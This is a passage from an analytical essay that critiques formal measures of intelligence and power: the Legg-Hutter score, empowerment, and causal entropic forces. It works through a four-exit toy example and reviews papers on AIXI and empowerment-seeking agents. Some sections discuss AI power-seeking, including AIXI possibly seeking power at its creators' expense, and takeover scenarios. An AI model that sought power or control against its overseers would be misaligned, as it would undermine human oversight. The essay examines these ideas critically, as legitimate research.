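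The score doesn't support the drive claim. A high-scoring agent gains power where power brings reward and gives it up where doing so brings more. Some environments in the sum reward the agent only after it has handed control to someone else, and AIXI would hand it over once it had worked that out. AIXI doesn't value information separately from reward either. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it explores only when it expects the results to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough about its environment. The means claim depends on whether power brings reward in most environments, which can't be determined from the formula alone. A further claim, that universal agents like AIXI maximise empowerment, needs a separate argument.

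### Scores in the four-exit example

The full sum is impossible to calculate, but *Watts-Per-Intelligence* also gives a finite version, which is a weighted sum of an agent's performance on a list of tasks. The four-exit example can be treated as four tasks, each with a weight of 1/4. In each task, a different exit gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A notice in the start room shows which exit gives the reward.

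| Agent | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the announcement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes left, then uses the announcement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Moves at random | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always leaves by B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The random agent picks each door half the time. If it goes left, it then picks each of the three exits a third of the time, so it reaches A, B and C with probability 1/6 each and D with probability 1/2. These probabilities add up to 1, and each has a weight of 1/4, so the score is 1/4.

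By the same reasoning, any agent that ignores the announcement scores 1/4. This includes the agent that always leaves by B. It controls where it ends up just as reliably as the agent that scores 1, but its choice doesn't depend on which exit gives the reward.

The agent that always goes left understands the announcement and keeps three exits open for as long as it can. In this building, keeping those options open lowers its score, because it can't reach D when the reward is there and so loses a quarter of the available reward.

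Adding an environment in which agents can't influence their reward doesn't change their ranking. For example, if a fifth task gives a reward at all four exits and each task has a weight of 1/5, the scores become 1, 4/5, 2/5 and 2/5. The gaps between the scores shrink by a fifth, but only because the original four tasks now have less weight.

### The score depends on the reference machine

K is the length of a program on a particular reference machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Changing the machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, because any of these machines can simulate any other. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machine was simple, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one machine.

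The weights matter even in the building. Suppose D has a weight of 0.7 and the other exits have 0.1 each. The agent that always goes left now scores 0.3 and falls behind the random agent, which scores 0.4. The agent that uses the announcement still scores 1, because it knows which task it faces before it acts.

AIXI has no announcement to rely on. Leike and Hutter exploit this by giving most of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. They can then make AIXI's score as close to 0 as they like while the highest possible score stays close to 1. They also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some choice of machine gives that policy a score close to the highest possible.

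The bias can also be built into AIXI itself. Leike and Hutter do this with what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of starting weights that makes AIXI expect to go to hell if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as that policy earns a little reward, AIXI never risks trying anything else. If the policy gets every third digit of a sequence right, AIXI will also get a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip.

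One could object that these machines are rigged. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine and be simulated by it, with a short extra program in each direction. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

The proposal may not exclude enough either. By their bounds, a machine rigged to make AIXI dogmatic can simulate an ordinary machine with about ten extra bits, if AIXI is meant to keep to its policy until expected reward falls below 0.001. The reverse simulation takes more bits when the favoured policy is complicated, but doing nothing is very simple.

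Ranking agents requires some weighting of environments. Without weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when all computable environments count, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it forever and gives a rival no reward from the moment the rival acts differently.

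Researchers disagree about what could justify the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many different environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such sum assumes we can compare performance in different environments and combine it into one number. Choosing a better reference machine would not resolve doubts about whether skill at chess and skill at calming a baby belong on one scale.

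*From AGI to ASI* doesn't use the score literally. It suggests that researchers could give more weight to tasks that interest humans now or in the future. Excluding all other tasks would be stricter, but would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that the score is objective, but it leaves the argument about control untouched.

An environment that the agent can't affect adds the same amount to every agent's score, whatever the weights. Influence over reward is necessary for a difference in score, but it doesn't guarantee one. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which every policy gets the same score if the agent has a fixed lifespan. For each environment, the machine gives equal weight to versions with the agent's buttons rewired in every possible pattern, so a policy's gains and losses across the wirings cancel out. The agent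 that always leaves by B and the one that always leaves by D tie at 1/4 for a similar reason.

### Being unable and not trying

The Legg-Hutter score depends only on what an agent does, so it can miss intelligence that the agent has but doesn't use. Raven's matrices, a test in which the subject picks the shape that completes a pattern, has the same weakness. If a bored child ticks boxes at random, her result shows very little about what she could have done. Legg and Hutter set such unused intelligence aside, which is more appropriate for a test of intelligence than for a definition of it.

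The problem is clearest at the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter point out that the lowest possible score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimizes its reward. If we replaced every reward *r* with 1 − *r*, this agent would have the highest score. It needs the same knowledge and foresight as AIXI, so scoring extremely low is as hard as scoring extremely high.

In the building, an agent that read the notice and always avoided the rewarded exit would score 0, below the 1/4 that the random agent scores without understanding anything. A tester who saw the agent score 0 many times should conclude that it could read.

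One fix is to score the best an agent would do if it tried, in line with the conditional analysis of ability. This would score the bored child fairly, but the tester would need to know what counts as trying for a given machine, and the machine's behaviour alone may not show that. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem by ignoring motives. Its high scores are also more informative than its low ones, since an agent can fail on purpose but can't do well across a wide range of environments without the ability to do so.

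The score does count one kind of motivation as part of intelligence, a willingness to pursue whatever the environment rewards. This is still very different from the drive claim.

### Whose goals count?

In the formula, an environment includes a reward function as well as rules about what happens next. Two identical buildings with rewards at different exits are therefore two environments, and the agent's own wishes don't affect the score. A woman who runs a marathon to keep a slow friend company may achieve exactly what she wanted and finish last, but a test that rewarded speed would count her run as a failure.

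This fits poorly with the phrase "ability to achieve goals", which most readers would take to mean the agent's own goals. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. They put the goal system inside the environment for convenience. They kept it out of the agent's control because a perfect agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

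Testing agents on many assigned goals, and averaging the results, removes the advantage of wanting something easy. An agent that wanted only to stay where it was would achieve its own goal in almost any environment, but nobody would call it highly intelligent.

That averaging makes the score resemble power, which also covers a wide range of outcomes. But to measure power, we can keep the agent's skill fixed and compare its positions. For example, someone in the hall can still reach three exits, while someone at exit D can reach only one. The Legg-Hutter score compares different agents over the same set of starting positions, so being in a weak position doesn't lower a skilled agent's score.

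### An agent outside its world

In the formula, the agent and its environment exchange signals but are otherwise separate. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her brain. Her character can die, but nothing in the game can change how she makes decisions. A real AI system, however, runs on a computer that someone could unplug, damage or reprogram.

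AIXI can't correctly represent its own place in the world. It considers only environments that are computable, at least in the sense that a program could approximate them ever more closely from below, and AIXI isn't computable even in this sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, for the same reason, AIXI can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. The paper's framework, as *From AGI to ASI* explains, lets an agent reason about environments that include other universal agents.

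Wyeth and Hutter test a more direct change. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions with the same kinds of rules it uses to predict the rest of the world. They then consider about the simplest environment in which an agent has control, with two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. They prove that for some sequences of button presses, joint AIXI never properly learns which reward each button gives, so an agent that only predicts its own behaviour can fail to discover that it has control.

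The result is less damaging than it sounds, because an adversary chooses the button presses in the proof, and joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. They don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

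Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older proposal, reflective AIXI, which gives the programs that the agent considers access to a special kind of oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it reasons about, so those environments can contain agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, which they call a serious limitation.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, with a model in which the agent is only bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. But unlike the Legg-Hutter score, it accounts for the possibility that the environment can overwrite the agent, so the agent may or may not control whether it will still be pursuing the same goal tomorrow.

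## Intelligence as keeping options open: empowerment

The Legg-Hutter score needs a reward in every environment. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a measure that doesn't depend on any particular goal. They called it empowerment and summarized the advice that goes with it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The measure was meant to capture what cases like these have in common: a chimpanzee that rises in its group gains a wider choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can do more things, whatever she turns out to want.

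The idea came partly from board games. Othello players improved their strategy when they began to pay attention to mobility, the number of moves open to a player. But counting moves isn't enough in general, because an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything.

### Counting options in bits

Empowerment uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to decide whether to set a light switch up or down, and a neighbour can see the light through her window but not the switch. Before he looks, he has 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch's position. If the switch works, seeing the light removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between switch and light is 1 bit. If someone has cut the wire, the mutual information is 0. If faulty wiring gives the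 wrong result one time in ten, he still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty after looking, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

If the woman always leaves the switch up, the neighbour learns nothing from the light, even though the switch works perfectly. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

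Here A is a sequence of actions of some fixed length, p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a, S is the agent's sensor reading after the sequence, and I is mutual information. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

When every action has a fixed result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. In the example, an agent at the start can reach any of four exits in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. To achieve this maximum, the agent must reach each exit a quarter of the time, so it must go left three times out of four. If it picks each door equally often, it leaves by D half the time, and its actions carry only about 1.79 bits. In the hall, three exits remain, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Behind the right door, empowerment is 0 bits because the agent will leave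 by D whatever it does.

These figures depend on how far ahead we look. Over a single step, the agent at the start can reach only the hall or the room on the right, which gives 1 bit. The figures also depend on what the agent perceives. If it couldn't tell exits A and B apart, it would have 1.58 bits at the start and 1 bit in the hall. In *Empowerment* (2005), a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect, that neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

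Empowerment is a measure of power, and it describes an agent's position more than its mind. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment. A program with internet access has more empowerment than an identical copy on an isolated machine, and the ruler has more than the mathematician.

Connecting empowerment with intelligence requires a further claim, usually that intelligent agents seek empowerment. For example, the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* says that human intelligence comes mainly from learning driven by empowerment. This is close to the drive claim, but adds a numerical measure of empowerment.

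*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that an agent driven by empowerment has to compare situations, since the same actions can have different effects in different surroundings. In the building, the agent would compare 1.58 bits in the hall with 0 bits behind the right door and go left. It wouldn't then have to pick an exit at random, because the random choices are only a way to score a position. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the action probabilities that produce the maximum are different from the ones an empowerment-driven agent follows.

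### When keeping options open pays

Suppose that each of the four exits is equally likely to lead to the reward, and that a notice shows which one does. The value of the left door depends on when the agent sees the notice.

| When the agent learns which exit pays | Success if it always goes left | Success if it always goes right | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first door | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
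| After the first door | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Never | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If the notice comes after the first door, going left is clearly better. The agent gets the reward whenever it is at A, B or C, which is three times out of four, while an agent that goes right gets it only when it is at D. If the notice comes before the first door, an agent that always prefers more options still goes left, and misses the reward when it is at D.

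If the notice never comes, the extra exits don't help. The agent that goes left is in the correct part of the building three quarters of the time, but it then has to guess among three exits, so it picks the correct one 1/4 of the time (3/4 × 1/3). More options help an agent that will learn something useful before it has to choose.

Even when the notice is due after the first door, the door that leads to more exits can be the worse choice. Suppose all the exits are still equally likely to pay, but D pays 10 and the others pay 1. Going right then earns 2.5 on average, and going left earns 0.75. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits in the hall and 0 behind the right door, because the formula doesn't include the rewards or their probabilities.

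### Agents with no other goal

Klyubin and colleagues tested whether empowerment identifies useful places. They simulated an agent on an endless grid that can stand still or step to one of four neighbouring cells. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. When they added a box that the agent can't move, the box blocked some paths and empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits. A pushable box raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent controls where the box ends up as well as where it stands. If the agent can't perceive the pushable box, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere.

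They also mapped empowerment in a maze of a hundred cells. Within ten moves, an agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst position and about 85 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short routes to the rest of the maze. Nobody had told the program what boxes or junctions were for. But these experiments only mapped empowerment and didn't let an agent act on the map.

Later researchers built agents that use empowerment to choose their actions, mostly in small environments because it is hard to calculate in large ones. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), for example, reports that agents using a variant of the measure behaved robustly in a noisy hallway with obstacles and in a race where another agent sometimes interfered.

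Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, tried a much larger world, a version of the survival game Crafter. The character can collect materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight, and it sees only part of the map. The agent received no reward for doing any of this. Instead, Ji and colleagues trained two policies together:

- The first policy learns a repertoire of skills, meaning distinct ways of behaving. It earns reward when a classifier can tell from the later state of the game which skill it was using. The more distinguishable skills it has from a given starting point, the higher the estimated empowerment there.
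- The second policy receives that estimate as its reward, so it learns to travel to places from which many skills work. In each training episode it moves first, and then one of the skills runs from wherever it has arrived.

Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Klyubin and colleagues had suggested treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, which brings its empowerment to zero, so it makes sense that an agent whose only goal is empowerment would protect itself.

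The result shows that seeking options can produce behaviour that looks sensible, but Ji and colleagues had already decided which options mattered. They measured empowerment only over the character's inventory, leaving out health, hunger and thirst because full control over those would include, for instance, a skill for making the character less healthy. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) raises the related worry that an agent may specialise in the quirks of whatever description of the world it is given.

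Without such a choice, useless control counts as much as useful control. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. If evolution selected for empowerment, the creature would keep both the flash and the eyes, even if they were never useful.

### Do universal agents seek empowerment?

Ji and colleagues gave their agents empowerment as a goal. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that the most intelligent possible agents would seek empowerment without being given that goal. On their account, such agents acquire power partly to secure future reward, which fits the means claim, and partly because of an intrinsic drive to keep their options open. If they are right, the drive claim is true at least of agents at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale.

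Their argument starts with Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). AIXI, the agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, searches through every possible future, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ, and updates the weights by observing its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will follow ζ afterwards.

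Hayashi and Takahashi add a second term to this rule, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that actually follow another. The divergence D(π*‖ζ) is zero if the mixture ζ matches the optimal policy π*, and positive otherwise. They intend the term to pull ζ towards π*. A coefficient λ sets the term's strength, and setting λ to zero gives the original Self-AIXI.

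The next ingredient is variational empowerment, an approximation for cases where the exact figure is too hard to compute. To calculate mutual information, we need to know, for each outcome, how likely it is that each sequence of actions produced it. The approximation replaces these probabilities with a guess, q. For any fixed way of choosing actions,

variational estimate = mutual information − divergence of q from the true probabilities.

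A poor guess makes the estimate too low, and a perfect guess makes it exact.

Hayashi and Takahashi then connect the two parts by setting the true probabilities equal to the optimal policy π* and the guess q equal to the mixture ζ. The error in the empowerment estimate becomes a sum of the same divergences D(π*‖ζ) that they added to Self-AIXI. They say that since Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, the divergence shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent seeks states with many options, even when they bring no immediate advantage in reward.

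That conclusion doesn't follow, because the maximum is over guesses, not over places the agent could go. Suppose an agent in the hall leaves by each of the three exits a third of the time. If the guess q gives the exit the agent chose a probability of 1/2, the estimate is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/3), or about 0.58 bits. As q improves towards certainty, the estimate rises to 1.58 bits, but the agent still has the same three exits. Behind the right door, the agent can do only one thing, so the guess is perfect from the start and the estimate is already at its maximum of 0 bits. The divergence ends up at zero in both places, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the hall.

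The shrinking divergence can show only that an approximation has become accurate. Ji and colleagues explicitly distinguish how good a state is from how good a set of policies is in that state. Learning better skills improves only the policies, so they needed a second policy, with its own reward, to move the agent towards states with more options. Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation includes nothing that moves the agent towards such states.

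Substituting policies for probabilities is also doubtful. Mutual information uses the probability of earlier actions given an outcome, whereas a policy gives the probability of the next action given past observations. If we put policies into the formula, it measures how much the agent's observations influence its actions, which is the reverse of empowerment. Abel et al. (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this quantity plasticity and find a tension between plasticity and empowerment.

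The evidence also doesn't establish that the divergence shrinks to zero. Catt and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, but different policies can get the same reward. If exits A and B both gave a reward of 1, an agent that always left by A would get the same reward as one that always left by B, yet the divergence between their policies would be infinite.

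A smaller problem is that Hayashi and Takahashi call λ positive in one passage and negative in another. It must be negative in the rule for choosing actions if the extra term is to favour what the optimal policy favours, but positive in the overall objective if reducing the divergence is to count as an improvement. They could probably fix this inconsistency, but doing so wouldn't add the missing preference for states with more options.

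Their account of the extra term also counts against their conclusion. They say the term doesn't change which policy is optimal, and that the agent eventually performs as well as AIXI. If the agent reads that D gives the reward, the optimal policy is to go right, into the room with zero bits of empowerment. A Self-AIXI that matches AIXI's performance must do the same, so the reward must eventually outweigh any attraction to options the agent had while learning.

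In slides titled *20250529_AGI開発のジレンマ* (2025), or "The dilemma of AGI development", Hayashi goes further and claims that an agent can't reach AIXI without maximising empowerment, so developers who want AGI will have to strengthen its autonomy, which tends to make it less obedient. The original Self-AIXI is a counterexample to the first part, because Catt and colleagues' convergence proof uses a rule that contains only expected reward.

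Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, so their case rests on the derivation. They also claim that AIXI's planning is equivalent to active inference, a theory on which agents act to reduce surprise and uncertainty. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compared an active-inference agent with an empowerment-maximising one in a small simulated world with food. The two agents started from identical conditions but behaved in qualitatively different ways. This gives reason to doubt that active inference and empowerment are as close as the derivation suggests, though it doesn't refute a claim about ideal agents.

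Hayashi and Takahashi's most intuitive argument is an example in which an agent must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and one with few. They say that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the region with more actions because it might discover valuable strategies there. But AIXI also counts long-term reward. If it expected the extra actions to lead to more reward later, it would choose that region without any separate preference for having options.

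*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this more modest view, saying that maximising expected reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power as a means, even at its creators' expense. That could be just as dangerous, but it would not support the claim that agents seek power for its own sake, only that they seek it as a means.

### Options that nobody uses

The main objection to treating options as valuable in themselves is that people want them because they expect to use some of them. If the woman with two hundred thousand dollars in savings were certain never to spend any of it, and took no comfort in having it, it is hard to see how losing it would harm her.

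Suppose the agent in the building may also stand still. Starting from the first room, it can be in any of seven places after two steps: that room, the hall, the room on the right, or one of the four exits. Its empowerment there is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. From the hall it can reach only four places, which gives 2 bits. An agent that cared only about keeping its options open, and so always chose the highest two-step empowerment, would therefore stay in the first room forever and never use any of the exits.

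*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) turns the objection into a theorem about a robot meant to help a person. In one case, the person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give her a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can let her actions affect the goals. She can then reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits.

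She can always get what she wants with the second arrangement and never with the first. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. We can make the gap as wide as we like by adding more switches and more steps.

Empowerment isn't usually that far off, but it is only a reasonable, rough guide to useful control, even in conditions that favour it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, so none of her control could be useless. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a measure that rises with her chances of reaching her goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

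A defender of empowerment can reply that an agent often doesn't know what it will want. A student who doesn't know what career she'll choose has a good reason to keep up her mathematics, even though she may never need it. Klyubin and colleagues similarly recommend status, money and control as a rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do. If the notice is due later, the left door is the better choice for the same reason.

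The reply is sound, but it makes the value of an option depend on how likely the agent is to use it. The student has less reason to study mathematics as she becomes surer of her plans, and she never had a strong reason if studying it means giving up something she already knows she wants. This is the means claim applied to goals that the agent doesn't have yet.

A creature could still evolve, or be built, to like having options for their own sake, since no one can predict every goal it will need to pursue. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that such a general preference might help individuals survive and speed up evolution. A creature with a strong enough preference for options would have a real drive for power. It would go left even after reading that D is rewarded, but that would be a poor reason to call it more intelligent than a creature that goes right.

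## Physical accounts: open futures and optimisation

Klyubin and colleagues thought that evolution might give some creatures a general preference for having options. The physicist Alex Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer went further, describing something like that preference as a physical force and suggesting that this force produces intelligent behaviour. Other broadly physical accounts focus on how far a system changes the world rather than how much it could still do.

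### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this pull an entropic force, and it depends only on the arrangements available now.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, apply the same idea to futures. They replace arrangements with paths, where a path is everything a system does between now and some later time τ. Chance allows many paths from the same starting point, and causal path entropy measures how many there are and how evenly the probability is spread among them. For a system with a finite number of paths it is

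S_c(X, τ) = k_B Σ *p* ln(1/*p*),

where X is the present state, the sum runs over every path that starts there, and *p* is the probability of each path. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, only converts the result into physical units. If we leave it out and use base-2 logarithms, the answer comes out in bits. The force is then

F = T_c ∇S_c.

The gradient, ∇S_c, points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and is larger where the rise is steeper. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strong the push in that direction is.

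For example, suppose a particle moves at random along a row of five cells. At each step it goes left or right with equal probability, except that from an end cell it can only go inwards. Over two steps, the middle cell has four equally likely paths, so its path entropy is 2 bits. The cells on either side of it have 1.5 bits, because one of their two possible first steps leads to an end cell, which leaves only one option for the second step. The end cells have 1 bit. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle, where the gradient is zero.

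The force vanishes if τ is zero, because there are no futures to compare. It also vanishes if every place is like every other, as in an endless row of identical cells. Finally, it vanishes if nothing in the system or its environment is random, because each starting point then has exactly one path.

In the four-exit example, an agent that moves at random has a path entropy of 1.58 bits in the hall and 0 bits behind the right door. The force would push it through the left door.

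### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force on four simple mechanical systems. In the first, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.

The second was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. Their explanation is that an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle, while a hanging pole needs a lot of energy to do so. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, leaving it fewer kinds of movement.

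The other two simulations imitated intelligence tests for animals. In the tool puzzle, a large disk stood for an animal and a small disk for a tool. Another small disk, stuck inside a narrow tube, stood for something the animal might want. The large disk didn't fit into the tube. The force drove it into the tool disk, which flew into the tube and knocked the other disk loose. The large disk then pushed the freed disk around.

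In the cooperation puzzle, two disks in separate compartments could each press on one handle of a string. Pressing together pulled a third disk much more strongly than pressing separately or at different times. The two disks started from different positions, so they had to coordinate. They lined up, pressed together and brought the third disk within reach.

The disks behave as if they were curious about the objects because the formula counts the paths of everything in the system, including the parts that the force doesn't act on. A disk adds far more variety to the possible futures when it is loose and can bounce around than when it is stuck in a tube.

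These behaviours appeared when the force was strong enough and its time horizon, τ, was long enough. For the pole, the force had to be strong enough to lift it, and τ had to be longer than the pole would take to swing through half a circle.

### Which comes first, intelligence or control?

Wissner-Gross told io9 in 2013 that the effort to control "all possible futures" may come before intelligence, reversing the usual science-fiction story in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. He added that artificial general intelligence might even be redefined as an effect of a process that tries to avoid confinement. In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, he says that scientists should see intelligence as a process that tries to maximise future freedom of action, rather than as a fixed property.

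This is the strongest form of the drive claim, because it makes the effort to gain control the source of intelligence. Such a system wouldn't necessarily be hostile. Wissner-Gross pointed to the two disks with the string as evidence that systems may cooperate when cooperation opens more futures than competition does. But if he were right, nobody could build an intelligent system that didn't act to keep its options open.

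The simulations show at most that a push towards open futures is enough to produce some behaviour that looks intelligent. They can't show that this push is necessary, because other pushes can produce the same behaviour. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022), a simulated cart received a reward of 1 for every moment in which its pole stayed within 36 degrees of upright and the cart stayed away from the borders. It kept the pole close to vertical, because that was the safest position. A second cart, which sought variety in its own future actions, kept swinging the pole from side to side. The steady pole therefore came from the reward, not from a drive for open futures.

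Another difficulty is that the force depends on the future, so something has to work out the possible futures before the force can act. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017) describes a related model of groups of moving agents, in which the program generates hypothetical trajectories for each agent and calculates the force from them. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) likewise reports that, on this theory, a system must predict future histories very quickly to behave intelligently. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might do this by sampling possible futures from learned models of the world.

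Most people count learning a model of the world and using it to foresee consequences as a large part of intelligence. If an agent has to do that before it can seek open futures, then seeking them can't be the source of its intelligence. A defender could say that the two develop together, with a crude model supporting a weak drive toward open futures, which then rewards better models. That is possible, but a defender who says so gives up the claim that the drive comes first.

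Wissner-Gross's own example of the board game Go supports the same conclusion. He says that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible *wins*. Such a program ignores the futures in which it loses, however many there are, and will choose a move that leaves very few continuations if it wins in nearly all of them. It keeps options open for the sake of a goal, which is the means claim. People do the same when they deliberately give up options, as a couple does by putting their savings into a house they plan to live in for forty years.

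### Is there such a force?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the theory in the *New Yorker* soon after it appeared. Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that one of their objections was that the physics is made up, because real particles don't obviously move in ways that keep their futures open. Real entropic forces, like the pull of a rubber band, don't depend on future states.

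Philip Ball, a science writer, replied that physicists often explore what would happen under an invented rule, and that this helps them see which features of a phenomenon are essential. This is a fair defence of the paper as physics, but a weaker defence of the claim about where intelligence comes from, because a force that doesn't exist in nature can't have produced natural intelligence. Ball grew more sceptical when he watched a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, which said that its software could earn money by trading stocks without being told to. He couldn't tell whether the software had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market.

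*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle without a new force, as a statement about an observer's ignorance. If we know nothing about which path an agent will take, we should give every available path the same probability. In the building, three of the four paths go through the left door, so we should expect the agent to go left with probability 3/4. This prediction may be sensible, but it doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

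A more technical objection concerns whether the formula yields the force at all. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that in the simpler simulations it should give no force. His argument has three steps:

1. If a system's next state depends only on its present state and chance, its path entropy is the sum of the uncertainties that each step is expected to add.
2. In the simulations, the random pushes are equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same uncertainty wherever the system is.
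3. Path entropy is therefore the same at every starting point, its gradient is zero, and there is no force.

In the row of five cells, the end cells had less path entropy because the wall removed one of the two possible steps. Kappen points out that the walls in the simulations are elastic, so a particle pushed towards the wall bounces off and follows a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall, and the push still has a distinct result. If the walls in the five-cell example were elastic too, every cell would have 2 bits of path entropy and nothing would drive the particle to the middle.

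He allows that the argument might fail if part of the system is hidden, which could save the results for the tool and cooperation puzzles but not for the particle or the pole. He also considers treating time as continuous. Path entropy then becomes infinite and would have to be measured relative to some standard way of moving, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. They don't seem to have answered him in print. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, separately calls their claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

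Kappen's objection looks serious, because it relies only on the definition and the stated conditions of the simulations. But seeking options can still balance a pole. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* using empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced eight years before *Causal Entropic Forces*. They simulated a motor too weak to lift a hanging pendulum directly and made it always act to increase its empowerment, looking only half a second ahead. The motor rocked the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top, which took about ten seconds or a little longer, depending on the version of the measure. It then held the pendulum there with very small pushes. The same rule balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum driven only at the middle joint.

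So the balancing doesn't need a new law of physics. Researchers can get it from a measure that avoids Kappen's difficulty and counts something different from what path entropy counts.

### Open futures that nobody controls

Suppose the agent in the hall no longer chooses its exit, and someone rolls a die instead: 1 or 2 sends the agent out through A, 3 or 4 through B, and 5 or 6 through C. Three futures are still open and equally likely, so the path entropy is still 1.58 bits. But the agent's actions no longer affect where it ends up, so its empowerment has fallen to zero.

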